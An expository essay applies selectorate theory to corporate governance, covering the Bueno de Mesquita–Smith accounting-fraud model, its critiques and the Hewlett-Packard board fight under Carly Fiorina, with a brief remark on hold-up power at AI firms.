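# Selectorate theory applied to companies, sports federations and the control of AI firms

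## The theory and how it translates to a company, 1999 to 2004

Selectorate theory is a political science theory of how leaders keep power. It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and explains their behaviour by how many supporters they need and how large the pool of possible replacements for those supporters is. Leaders who need only a few supporters, and could easily replace them, are secure in office even if they govern badly, while leaders who need a great many have to produce results that all those supporters notice.

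The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed the theory for governments, starting with articles on specific questions. In *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (1999), they asked why some political systems are more prone than others to failed policies. Later that year, in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), they argued that democratic leaders start only the wars they expect to win, because defeat is more likely to cost them their office. They set out the general model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and, at book length, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then applied it to companies on the US stock market in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (2004). Like a political leader, a chief executive depends on other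 people for her job, has money to hand out and usually wants to stay.

### The terms

The leader is the person whose survival in office the theory tries to explain. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and who might also become one of the leader's supporters and be rewarded for it. Someone who has a vote but no prospect of reward is a doubtful member, as is someone who has influence but no say in the choice. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives two examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, 197 barons and the pope chose his successor from three candidates, and those 198 people were the whole selectorate. The Soviet selectorate included nearly every adult, because almost any citizen had some tiny chance of rising to prominence. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose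 support the leader needs to stay in office, and each of its members is an essential supporter.

Leaders win support with private goods and public goods. Private goods, which in a state include monopolies, bribes and jobs for relatives, go only to essential supporters. Public goods, such as working courts or national defence, reach everybody, including the leader's enemies. Which works better depends on W, as an example in the 2002 article shows. A leader has $1,000, enough to fund a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she has ten essential supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she has a hundred, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. The preference switches at fifty supporters, where each share of the cash is also worth $20.

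In a company the terms map roughly like this:

| Term | In a state | In a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | President, monarch, party secretary | Chief executive |
| Selectorate (S) | Voters, party members, a royal family | Shareholders, above all the large ones |
| Winning coalition (W) | The voters, officers or officials the leader cannot do without | The directors and senior managers the chief executive cannot do without |
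| Private goods | Monopolies, bribes, patronage | Salaries, board fees, perquisites, grants of stock |
| Public goods | Rule of law, defence, public health | Dividends, a higher share price |

Dividends are not public goods in the economist's strict sense, since a dollar that goes to one shareholder cannot go to another. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith concede this, but they treat dividends as public goods because every share receives the same amount, so the chief executive cannot leave any shareholder out. An owner with a tenth of the shares therefore gets a tenth of the "public" good. Their popular book *The Dictator's Handbook*, first published in 2011, concludes from this that a very large shareholder who also sits in the winning coalition will prefer dividends and a rising share price to any private reward.

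The selectorate is harder to define. The *Handbook* describes most listed companies as having millions of "interchangeables" (all the shareholders), a much smaller set of "influentials" (big individual and institutional holders) and often no more than 10 to 15 "essentials". But someone who owns a handful of shares has almost no chance of a seat on the board, and so hardly belongs to the selectorate by the theory's definition. The 2004 paper therefore treats the effective selectorate as far smaller than the number of shares, and as shrinking when ownership becomes more concentrated.

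The two authors start their estimate of W by counting officers and directors, about 12 in their typical firm, but admit that some of these people simply do a job for pay and have no part in keeping the chief executive in place. The measure is also rough because boards normally decide by majority, so counting every director and senior manager will often overstate how many people the chief executive needs.

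### The game between a chief executive and a rival

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that managers care most about keeping their jobs, because a long career is worth more than a quick gain and because they value being in charge. Economists often describe the conflict inside a company as one about greed, in which unrestrained managers enrich themselves at the owners' expense. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the chief executive has resources R to allocate in each round. She gives private goods g to each of her W supporters and buys an amount x of public goods at price p, so gW + px cannot exceed R. She keeps whatever she does not spend, as pay or for purposes of her own.

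Each round then has three steps:

1. The chief executive and a rival announce, at the same time, which selectors they would include in their coalitions and what mix of private and public goods they would provide.
2. The selectors choose. The rival takes over only if he breaks her coalition, which the loss of a single member is enough to do, and also has W supporters of his own.
3. Everyone learns which selectors the winner likes best.

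The game repeats without end, with a new rival every time.

The theory depends on the third step. Every potential leader ranks the selectors by affinity, which could be anything from friendship to a shared outlook, and nobody knows a rival's ranking until he is in office. In the 2004 version, affinity only breaks ties between people who are otherwise equally useful, but that is enough. Once in office, a leader fills her coalition with the selectors at the top of her list. A sitting chief executive has already done this, so her supporters can expect her to choose them again. A rival needs whoever will help him today, but after he has won he will want the people he likes best, who may be entirely different. His helpers therefore have no reason to believe him if he promises them a permanent place.

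Many examples come from revolutions. The *Handbook* recounts that 12 of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed in January 1959 had resigned or lost their posts by the end of the year, and that Castro removed four more in 1960.

A selector who helps the rival to power therefore has the same chance as anyone else of a place in the rival's lasting coalition, W/S. With 12 places and 100 candidates, that is 12%. Supporters tend to stay with a leader because a successor would probably leave them out, and the theory calls this the loyalty norm. The name is a little misleading, since supporters in the model stay because they have calculated their chances, not out of loyalty in the ordinary sense. A leader can also make supporters more obedient without giving them anything, by widening the pool of people who could replace them. Louis XIV of France did this when he opened army commands and high office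 to men from outside the old aristocracy.

Something similar happens on company boards. You, Shin and Chung studied the boards of S&P 500 companies from 1998 to 2018, and the Strategic Management Society's *Powerful Board Allies Are a CEO's Best Weapon* summarizes their findings. A large and powerful enough group of allied directors lowers a chief executive's risk of dismissal, especially when the company's performance declines. The allies fear losing the favours the relationship brings them. The researchers explain this mainly by group psychology, so their study is better evidence for the pattern than for the calculation behind it.

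### When supporters stay

Let v(m) be what one supporter gets in a round when the leader spends m in the best possible way, and let u(m) be the value of the public goods alone, which is all that people outside the coalition get. Let d be the discount factor, the weight people put on a reward one round away. If d = 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now.

A supporter who stays receives v(m) in every round, a stream worth v(m)/(1 − d) today. A supporter who defects gets a windfall first, because the rival can offer to spend everything he will control, R, in his first round. From then on he behaves like any other incumbent and spends m, and the defector is inside his coalition with probability W/S and outside it otherwise. Supporters stay as long as

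v(m)/(1 − d) ≥ v(R) + [d/(1 − d)] × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

The chief executive looks for the smallest m that satisfies this condition, spends exactly that, and keeps the rest.

A stripped-down case makes the size of the effect visible. It is an illustration and leaves out a good deal of the 2004 model: suppose that there are only private goods, and that a supporter values money in simple proportion to the amount. Then v(m) is m/W, v(R) is R/W and u(m) is zero, and the condition reduces to

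m = (1 − d)R / (1 − dW/S)

Take a company with $100 million a year to hand out, 12 essential supporters and d = 0.9.

| Selectorate (S) | Chance of a place under a successor (W/S) | Payout needed (m), share of R | Per supporter, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 36% | $3.0 million |
| 23 | 52% | 19% | $1.6 million |
| 100 | 12% | 11% | $0.93 million |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.001% | 10% | $0.83 million |

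In the row for 100, the rival can offer each of twelve people $8.3 million in his first year, about nine times what they earn now. They still have no reason to move, because after that year they would have only a 12% chance of earning anything. Increasing the pool from 23 candidates to 100 saves the chief executive almost eight points of revenue, while increasing it from 100 to a million saves only about one more. The payout cannot fall below (1 − d)R however large the pool grows, and that floor depends entirely on how patient the supporters are. If d were 0.5, she would have to hand over at least half of R. She can pay patient supporters less, contrary to the usual view that patience helps people hold out for a better deal.

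The ordinary version of the model does not cover the top row. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that the logic changes once W is more than half of S + 1. If the rival needs 12 backers out of 15, the chief executive can survive by keeping any four people happy, because the rival is then left with eleven. Under the same simplifying assumptions, she could hold those four for about 4% of R instead of 36%. The theory's predictions about W and S reverse in this range, so the 36% is best read as arithmetic on the formula, showing how steeply the share of R needed to keep supporters rises as they become hard to replace. With W at 12, the ordinary version requires a pool of at least 23.

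### What the full model predicts

The 2004 model adds back public goods and assumes that supporters value each further dollar a little less. It has three main results. A larger winning coalition shifts spending from private to public goods, for the reason in the $1,000 example. It also makes the leader less secure, while a larger selectorate makes her more secure.

In the model's equilibrium, the chief executive always survives because she can always match the rival's best offer, so there are no dismissals to count. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith instead measure how secure she is by what she has left over, R − m. They reason that a chief executive with a large surplus can get through a bad year by paying her supporters out of it, while one who already spends nearly everything on them cannot. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the model, not a proven result. From this interpretation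 they derived the prediction about accounting fraud that gave their paper its title.

In a company, concentrated ownership means a small S, which puts the chief executive at risk unless she holds enough shares herself to be in effect the owner. That can happen well below 50% if the other shares are widely scattered. Her risk also changes over time. The model assumes that everyone learns a new leader's preferences at once, but in practice, as the 2002 article notes, this takes years. During that time, members of a small coalition cannot be sure of their own places, so a leader who depends on them is weakest at the start and grows safer the longer she lasts.

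These results imply that a leader who could write the rules would choose a small W and a large S. Among states, dictatorships that hold rigged elections with universal suffrage have this combination. The *Handbook* puts most publicly traded corporations in the same class, because with a dozen people at the top and a vast number of shareholders, the leader can keep supporters loyal at little expense and has wide discretion. But a larger S always hurts the leader's essential supporters. A larger W dilutes their rewards at first, but beyond a certain size it helps them, because the leader then has to spend more to keep anyone's support.

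The evidence on states, where the theory began, is weaker than the 2003 book made it look. To show that W matters apart from democracy in general, the book controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S could not account for, which credits W with everything it shares with democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2006) reran the regressions with democracy itself as the control, and most of the important findings disappeared. For government spending, the coefficient on W went from 2.32 to −4.47, so that larger coalitions went with lower spending instead of higher. This doesn't affect the reasoning inside the game, but it does mean that nobody should apply the theory to companies as a settled law of politics. Companies have no democracy score to confound the comparison, though board size is surely correlated with many other things.

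I would also expect the model to overstate how much a director has to lose.

Two facts about real companies weaken the loyalty norm. In the formula, an excluded defector receives only public goods, but a director or senior manager who loses one post can often find another. Someone with a strong reputation also has a far better chance than a random shareholder of a place under the next chief executive.

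### Formal control and hold-up power

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson (2015) raise a different difficulty. Many dictatorships have no formal rules for changing leaders, or have rules that make no difference, so it is unclear who belongs to S or W. This looks easier to settle in companies, because the law and the company's charter set out who elects the directors and how the directors dismiss a chief executive. Formal control is this legal right to appoint or remove the leader.

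Hold-up power is the ability to stop or badly damage an organization by withdrawing something it needs, such as labour, money, computing power or permission. Like votes, it can bring a leader down or keep one in place. A bank, a supplier, a regulator or a team of engineers can have it without a vote, while a small shareholder has a vote but no means of doing harm. A company that builds the most capable AI models needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, so votes and hold-up power can easily lie with different people.

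The 2004 model covers only formal control. It counts the people who choose the leader and treats regular employees only as people who work for pay. When applied to states, the theory is less strict and includes army officers in the selectorate if their rank lets them make and break leaders, whatever the constitution says. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, extended the theory to include revolutionary threats from people who act outside the rules. A leader can respond to such a threat by restricting the public goods that help opponents organize, such as freedom of assembly, or by providing more public goods to appease them. The choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from.

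The nearest thing to a revolution in a company is a mass walkout. Staff who walk out cannot appoint a new chief executive, but they can leave the board with very little to govern. In the model, a vote counts towards W, whereas a threat to leave changes R, and can change it for one contender and not the other. Suppose the staff would stay under the present chief executive but quit under her rival, and that their departure would halve what he has to offer. By the simplified formula, she could then keep her twelve supporters by spending about half as much. If the staff instead threaten to quit unless she goes, her own budget shrinks, and she may no longer be able to match his offer even with a friendly board.

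Hold-up power is harder to use than a vote, and less durable. A director loses little by voting against the chief executive, while employees who walk out give up their pay and need many colleagues to join them. Directors also keep their votes until their terms end or someone removes them, but employees can hold up a company only while it has no other way of getting the work done.

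## The first test on companies: predicting accounting fraud, 2004

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their company model on accounting fraud. In a Harris poll from the summer of 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, 90% of Americans blamed unrestrained greed among managers. The two political scientists accepted that greed explains some cases, such as the one at the conglomerate Tyco, but thought executives who falsify accounts are usually trying to keep their jobs after a bad year.

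A chief executive in trouble can misstate revenues and costs to hold up the share price for a while, because outsiders find these hard to check. Dividends and salaries are much harder to fake, since they take real cash and a missed payment would reveal the trouble. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expected that before a fraud, dividends and insiders' pay would be lower than usual for a company with similar governance, while growth in market value would look normal or better.

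More surprisingly, they predict that companies with large winning coalitions will perform better on the whole and also commit more fraud. A large coalition pushes the leader towards public goods, but it leaves her little surplus for a bad year, so she has more reason to lie about one. A chief executive who depends on a few well-paid allies can report terrible results and stay in the job.

A large selectorate should have the opposite effect on fraud, because a chief executive whose job is safe can be honest without fear of losing it. Fraud should become more likely as ownership becomes more concentrated, until the chief executive is in effect the owner and has nobody to deceive. It should therefore be most common at intermediate levels of concentration.

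### The sample and the measures

The sample combines 372 randomly chosen US public companies with 91 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had investigated for material misstatements in their accounts. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, compiled the cases for 1989 to 1999, and a Stanford University website supplied those for 2000 and 2001. Complete data exist for 1,395 firm-years, each covering one company in one year. Of these, 141 count as positive because the SEC alleged fraud in at least one of the next two years.

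No company reports the size of its winning coalition, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had to use stand-ins. They counted each company's officers and directors, who numbered between 2 and 31, and separately counted the officers who received stock options, assuming that a company gives options to the people who matter in its internal politics. Companies averaged only 2.6 such officers. The two counts have a correlation of just 0.37, which is low for two measures of the same thing. Outside directors enter with the opposite sign because, if two companies have the same total number of officers and directors, the one with more outsiders probably has fewer real insiders.

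They measured the selectorate by the number of shares outstanding and several indicators of how concentrated the holdings are. The share count is an odd choice, since a 1% stake is the same whether it consists of one share or 10,000. They defend it on the grounds that a company with only 100 shares could have at most 100 owners, and that splitting shares into cheaper ones tends to spread ownership.

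| Measure | What it stands for | Predicted effect on fraud | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers and directors | Larger W | More | More |
| Officers with stock options | Larger W | More | More |
| Outside directors, for a given total | Smaller W | Less | Less |
| Shares outstanding | Larger S | Less | More |
| Concentration of holdings | Smaller S | More, then less | More, then less |

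### Pay and growth in honest companies

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith first looked only at companies that faced no allegation for the current year or the next two. They measured private goods as the cash pay, fees and perquisites of directors and top managers, and divided this by the sum of that pay, dividends and the company's market value. This share averaged about 4%. Having three more coalition members was associated with a fall in the share to about 3%, and with about 10% more growth in market value over the year. Coalition size made no material difference to dividends.

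These effects are the sum of the estimates for both counts, so "three more members" means three new officers who all receive stock options. Adding three directors without options would lower the private share by only about 0.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The 4% and 3% also depend heavily on company size. As companies get bigger, top-team pay grows far more slowly than market value, and the number of officers rises. A large company would therefore have a small private share and a large "coalition" even if neither affected the other. The regression controls for the number of shares, which is only a rough measure of size. The causation in the growth result could also be reversed, since a company that is doing well can afford to hire officers and hand out options.

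### The fraud forecasts

The study predicted fraud with a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of company characteristics into a probability. Its 16 predictors included squared terms, which let an effect rise and then fall. In the full sample, one more inside officer with stock options raised the odds of later alleged fraud by about 18%, while one more outside director lowered them by about 9%. The study therefore links higher risk to the number of insiders, not to board size as such. This fits the theory, but it also fits the ordinary view that outside directors keep managers honest.

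The results for the selectorate are mixed. The risk of fraud rises with the concentration of holdings up to an index value of about 0.33, roughly twice the average, and then falls, as predicted. But doubling the number of shares raises the odds of fraud by about 60%, whereas the theory predicts a decrease. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith nevertheless describe the estimates as consistent with expectations for each variable. A simpler explanation is that the share count reflects company size, and large companies attract more investigations.

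They then estimated the model again on firm-years up to 1996 and used it to sort later ones into five risk classes:

| Risk class | Firm-years after 1996 | Followed by alleged fraud | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 163 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Low | 46 | 6 | 13% |
| Moderate | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| High | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Highest | 13 | 11 | 85% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen firm-year that preceded alleged fraud as riskier than a randomly chosen one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.88. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith instead split the companies at random into two halves, estimated the model on one half and tested it on the other, the average score over 1,000 splits was 0.785.

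They call the random splits a less realistic test because a real user would know a company's past. That is fair, but the lower figure from those splits is a better guide to whether the model has learned something general about fraud, because the split by date can put the same company on both sides. Enron and Xerox alone account for six of the 13 firm-years in the highest class, and four of those six were years of alleged fraud, so the model was partly recognizing frauds already under way.

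The split by date also lets later information into the estimates, so no one could have fitted this model in early 1997. A firm-year from 1996 counts as positive if the SEC alleged fraud for 1997 or 1998. Enron and Xerox in 1996 were both positive cases in the data used to fit the model because of alleged frauds in 1998 that the public did not yet know about.

Later work on fraud prediction had a similar problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020) presents a model that uses only financial data and covers all listed US companies from 1991 to 2008. Walker reran the model for *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021) and found some of the same fraudulent companies in both the training and the test data, which made the results look better. Bao, Ke and colleagues disputed that this affected their conclusions in *A Response to “Critique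 of an Article on Machine Learning”* (2021).

### Rare frauds and hidden ones

The 85% would be much lower in the market as a whole. About one firm-year in ten in the sample precedes alleged fraud, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith included every known case but only a sample of other companies. They point this out and group their predictions by percentile as a partial correction, but the grouping does not change the proportion of frauds in each group.

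The table allows a rough adjustment. The highest class caught 11 of the 29 firm-years that preceded alleged fraud (38%) and wrongly included 2 of the other 226 (0.9%). If the true rate is 2%, 200 of every 10,000 firm-years precede alleged fraud. The model would put about 76 of these in the highest class, along with about 87 others, so fewer than half of the firm-years in that class would precede alleged fraud. At a true rate of 1%, about 30% would. Using the model to choose companies for a closer look would still be much better than picking them at random, but a place in the highest class is far from proof of guilt. The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on only two false alarms.

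Some of those false alarms may have been frauds that nobody caught. The fall of Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers all had strong reasons to look hard for old problems. If fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies before the scandal, any extra fraud found among the former clients must be fraud that normal scrutiny misses.

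On this reasoning, only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. The true share is probably lower, because the extra scrutiny will have missed some frauds. The one-third estimate implies that about 10% of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, counting conduct that would have led to allegations if discovered. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies. Standard accounting measures of manipulation do not show that they were worse before 2001, though Andersen's reputation leaves room for doubt.

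The effect of undetected fraud on the 2004 results depends on how it is distributed across companies. If it is spread evenly, the model is somewhat better than it looks, because some of its apparent errors are correct predictions. If instead the SEC is more likely to catch fraud at large and prominent companies, the model partly predicts who gets caught. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith saw no basis for judging how the undetected cases are distributed, but the result for the number of shares makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

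### Use by auditors

The fraud model began as a commercial project. According to a 2010 blog review of Bueno de Mesquita's *The Predictioneer's Game*, he worked on it for Arthur Andersen in 2000, and the model put Enron, Andersen's own client, in the high-risk group. An undated Hoover Institution article, written after Enron's collapse, seems to describe an earlier version. In that version, 54% of the companies in the highest-risk group were later accused of fraud, as were 67% of those that had been in the group more than once.

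The article also links a greater focus on insider benefits to a higher risk of fraud. In the 2004 paper, by contrast, companies that later face allegations give insiders a smaller share than expected, although perquisites alone are still associated with more fraud. Two versions of one theory should not differ on the direction of such a basic relationship, and the difference suggests that the theory is quite open to interpretation after the results are known.

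Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor who developed the M-Score, a widely known fraud measure, also consulted for Andersen. He told the Kelley School of Business that his model had detected Enron before its collapse too. But the auditors' lawyers did not want such models used, because companies wrongly flagged as fraudulent might sue. Newer models nearly doubled the M-Score's success rate but produced many more false positives. Beneish says auditors don't use them because they would have to investigate every flagged company carefully.

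Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2004 study appears never to have been published in a journal. New York University's archive still lists it as a working paper, and there is no known replication.

### Whether the coalition explains the fraud

The M-Score, which uses patterns in a company's accounts and no measure of its winning coalition, also picked out Enron. A successful forecast is therefore weak evidence of why executives cheat. The selectorate explanation would gain support if adding W and S improved a forecast that already accounted for the company's size, growth and financial condition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith did not make that comparison.

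A rival explanation is that fraud results from financial strain and weak internal controls. The Richmond Fed's *Accounting for Corporate Behavior* summarizes a study of 1980s fraud cases by a national commission of accounting and finance professionals. The commission found that fraud often followed financial strain or a sudden downturn, typically at a fairly small company with weak internal controls in a fast-growing industry. Growth companies tend to pay low dividends and salaries that are small relative to their market value, which is also a warning sign in the selectorate model. The two explanations overlap, since a manager under financial strain may fear for her job, but the commission's explanation does not depend on her coalition being large.

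The evidence against greed is also weaker than it first appears. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that executives at companies accused of fraud were underpaid, because insiders' share of total rewards was 0.8 points below what the model predicted from the companies' governance. But their measure of pay leaves out stock options, the most direct way for an executive to profit from an inflated share price, so an executive with a modest salary and a fortune in options counts as underpaid. In the fraud model, which includes options separately, grants to top executives were associated with more fraud, though the estimate is imprecise, while grants to inside directors were associated with less.

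Market value is also in the denominator, so if false accounts push up the share price, pay and dividends shrink as a share of the total. The comparison includes the years of the alleged fraud as well as the two years before, so this effect may explain some of the shortfall.

Comparing each company with itself over time would remove many of these problems, because a company's industry and general character change slowly. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reran their performance tests this way, using firm fixed effects, the influence of governance weakened. This did not surprise them, because they had only 3.2 years of data on the average company and most coalitions barely changed in that time. Their defence is reasonable, but it means their evidence comes almost entirely from comparing different companies. Clarke and Stone had objected that the tests on countries attributed to W whatever effects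 it shared with democracy. The same objection applies here, with company size in place of democracy.

Research on boards is a more direct challenge. *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) studied 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Yermack measured their value by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Companies with larger boards had lower values, even after he controlled for size, industry, growth opportunities and insiders' shareholdings. An earlier version with 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (Yermack, 1994), found that value declined as board size rose from four to ten directors, then levelled off.

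Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the 1996 paper as a sign that the literature is divided. The results are partly compatible, because Yermack looked at the level of a company's value and counted only directors, while Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked at its growth and also counted officers. His findings on job security are harder to reconcile with theirs. He found that chief executives with small boards faced a stronger threat of dismissal, and NYU Stern's *Prof. David Yermack on the connection between a company's success* (2014) reports his view that this threat declines significantly as boards grow. The fraud argument assumes the opposite, that a large coalition puts the chief executive's job at risk and so leads her to lie.

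Yermack's companies chose their own boards, so something else could have caused both the large board and the low value. German law allows a cleaner test because it ties minimum board size to the number of domestic employees. The supervisory board, which hires and monitors the managers, must have at least 12 members in companies with 2,000 to 10,000 domestic employees and at least 16 in companies just above 10,000. In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) compared companies on either side of the 10,000-employee threshold. Those just above it had a return on assets 2 to 3 percentage points lower and a Tobin's Q about 0.20 lower.

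Companies could avoid the larger board by staying below 10,000 employees, so Jenter and colleagues also studied the rule's introduction in 1976. Returns at the affected companies fell by 1.3 to 2 points relative to the others. They found no evidence that larger boards dismiss chief executives less often, but these estimates are noisy. The German results give little support to Yermack's account of dismissals, but they count against the idea that adding directors makes a company perform better. Banks may be an exception. Adams and Mehran (2005), in *Corporate Performance, Board Structure and its Determinants in the Banking Industry*, found that banks with larger boards did not underperform between 1959 and 1999.

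Selectorate theory could still be correct despite all of this if board size is a bad measure of W. Directors on a big board may leave the monitoring to each other, in which case the chief executive needs the active support of only a few of them. Board size would be 12 whether the chief executive had to win over every director or only the two or three most influential ones, whom the rest follow.

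## Boards and shareholders: Hewlett-Packard and the research on captured boards, 1998 to 2014

If a chief executive needs the support of only a few directors, it matters who they are and how they got their seats. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate this in *The Dictator's Handbook* with Hewlett-Packard (HP), the Californian maker of computers and printers. HP's board hired Carly Fiorina from the telecoms supplier Lucent in July 1999. She led HP's purchase of the rival computer maker Compaq against the wishes of the founders' families, and the board forced her out in February 2005.

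### Fiorina's coalition

Fourteen directors chose Fiorina. Three were relatives of the founders, William Hewlett and David Packard, and three more were current or retired employees. None of the fourteen owed their seat to her, and she could not easily win over the families with private goods. Directors earned a little over $100,000 a year. *Why Carly’s big bet is failing* (Loomis, 2005) reports that Walter Hewlett, a founder's son, and the family interests around him held about 110 million shares. A one-dollar fall in the share price therefore cost them $110 million.

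The board had shrunk to 11 members by 2000 and ten by 2001. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret this as a new leader replacing an inherited coalition with a smaller, friendlier one. They interpret the Compaq merger, announced in September 2001, partly the same way, because it would bring Compaq's people onto the board and add Compaq's shareholders to the selectorate. Walter Hewlett led a proxy fight against the merger, in which each side asked shareholders for the right to vote their shares. Fiorina won narrowly in March 2002.

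The number of people she needed changed at every stage:

| Stage | Who decided | Votes Fiorina needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, July 1999 | 14 directors | 8 |
| Staying in office, 2000 | 11 directors | 6 |
| Staying in office, 2001 | 10 directors | 5, since a tie would not remove her |
| Merger agreement, September 2001 | The whole board | All |
| Merger vote, March 2002 | Owners of about 1.6 billion voted shares | Just over 800 million |
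| Staying in office after the merger, 2002 | 11 directors | 6 |

The board figures assume a simple majority with every director voting, but the merger agreement called for unanimous support from HP's board. This briefly made every director essential, since any one of them could have held up the deal. Ward's *The Battle for Hewlett-Packard* describes how Hewlett voted for the deal despite opposing it. A split board would have let Compaq reopen the price, and HP's lawyer had told Hewlett that he could still vote his own shares against the merger.

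At the shareholder vote, the families and their foundations cast about 18% of the votes, all against Fiorina, so she needed about 61% of the rest. She won by 45 million votes, or 2.8 percentage points. On the morning of the meeting, Deutsche Bank switched 17 million votes to her side, a week after HP opened a credit line there. The credit line looks very much like a private good for a pivotal supporter, but Fiorina would have won by about 11 million votes without the switch, and Hewlett lost the lawsuit in which he accused HP of coercing the bank.

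The board got rid of Fiorina after the Compaq merger, when selectorate theory implies she should have been safer than ever. The theory recommends a larger selectorate, new directors and better-paid supporters to a leader in trouble, and she had all three. HP had issued about 1.1 billion new shares on top of its existing 1.9 billion, which cut the Hewlett interests' stake from 5.8% to 3.7%. Five of her 11 directors came from Compaq, and Hewlett was off the board. In 2004 directors' pay doubled to at least $200,000, while the dividend stayed at 32 cents a share.

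### Politics or poor results?

Ward wrote in the spring of 2002, before the outcome was known, and contradicts the *Handbook* on several points. The *Handbook* lists David Woodley Packard, the other founder's son, among the directors who left in Fiorina's first year, but Ward writes that he resigned around the time the board decided to spin off HP's measurement business, before it had chosen Fiorina. The families also did not start out as a bloc hostile to her, since their three representatives on the board had backed her appointment and one of them, Susan Packard Orr, was known as an admirer. The *Handbook* also leaves out John Young, who ran the company between the founders and Fiorina's predecessor, Lewis Platt.

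The share price matters more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that HP's shares rose on the news of the merger and fell back when the heirs declared their opposition. But Ward reports that the shares fell 18.7% on the day of the announcement and rose 17% on the day in November when Packard and the Hewlett Foundation came out against the deal. On these figures, investors disliked the merger and welcomed the opposition to it, rather than punishing the infighting.

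Poor performance explains the dismissal at least as well, since directors who cared only about results had enough reason to replace Fiorina. Just before the dismissal, Loomis compared HP's results with the forecasts it had given shareholders before the merger vote. If the computer businesses had earned in 2004 the profit margins promised for 2003, pre-tax operating earnings would have been almost $2.4 billion higher, at about $7.7 billion. HP's shares were 13% below their price before the merger news, while shares in its competitor Dell had risen almost 90%. In August 2004 Fiorina had also announced quarterly earnings nearly 23% below what analysts expected.

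The coalition account does not explain Fiorina's removal well. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that higher fees could not satisfy directors who owned a lot of stock. But the two heirs who had led the opposition had both left the board by 2002, and Hewlett began selling his shares soon after he lost in court. The account could also have explained Fiorina's survival, by pointing to the smaller board and the Compaq directors, so the case is a weak test of it.

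Outsiders also find it hard to count a coalition's members. When Loomis asked two outside directors whether the board was split over Fiorina, both firmly denied it, but Fiorina lost her job within weeks.

Her successor, Mark Hurd, is a better but imperfect example for the theory. The board forced him out despite excellent results, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take as proof that ruling well is not enough to stay in power. But he left amid a personal scandal, and a board may act on a scandal without any change in who supports whom.

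### Bargaining for a friendlier board

The economists Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board can be an effective check on a chief executive who helps to choose its members. Their answer is that she has to bargain for friendly directors, and that her bargaining power comes from her perceived ability relative to possible successors. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, lay out the sequence:

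1. The company's results give the board a first indication of the chief executive's ability.
2. She and the board bargain over her pay and the board's independence, which in practice means who will fill vacant seats.
3. The board decides whether to investigate her ability further, at some cost to itself. A more independent board is more inclined to do so, and may dismiss her if it doesn't like what it finds.
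4. Everyone receives their payoffs.

A chief executive's success can lead her board to monitor her less, as an invented example shows. Suppose a replacement would be worth $50 million a year to the company, and the current chief executive is equally likely to be worth $90 million or $30 million. She is worth $60 million on average, so the board keeps her. An investigation that revealed her true worth would have a 50% chance of letting the board replace a $30 million executive with a $50 million one, so it is worth $10 million. After several excellent years, the directors think there is only a 10% chance that she is worth $30 million. The same investigation is now worth $2 million, and losing her would cost the company $34 million a year instead of $10 million. If she asks for friendlier directors, the board gives up little by agreeing.

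Selectorate theory also predicts that a leader will surround herself with friends over time, but in that theory she is secure because her supporters are easy to replace. Hermalin and Weisbach's model fits Fiorina's fall rather better, because it ties a leader's security to how hard she is to replace, and she loses that security when results turn bad.

Graham, Kim and Leary tested such predictions in *CEO-Board Dynamics* (2019), using more than 87,000 firm-years of data on US companies from 1918 to 2011. Boards did become less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, especially after good results, but the effect was tiny. The independent share of the board fell by 0.14 percentage points a year, so a ten-person board would take about 70 years to lose one independent director. The decline disappeared after 2002, when the US stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors.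 Chief executives also became more likely to chair the board as their tenure lengthened, which may have been a substitute for making the board less independent.

In the same data, companies replace a third of their directors on average around the arrival of a new chief executive, so the departures from HP's board in Fiorina's early years need no special political explanation.

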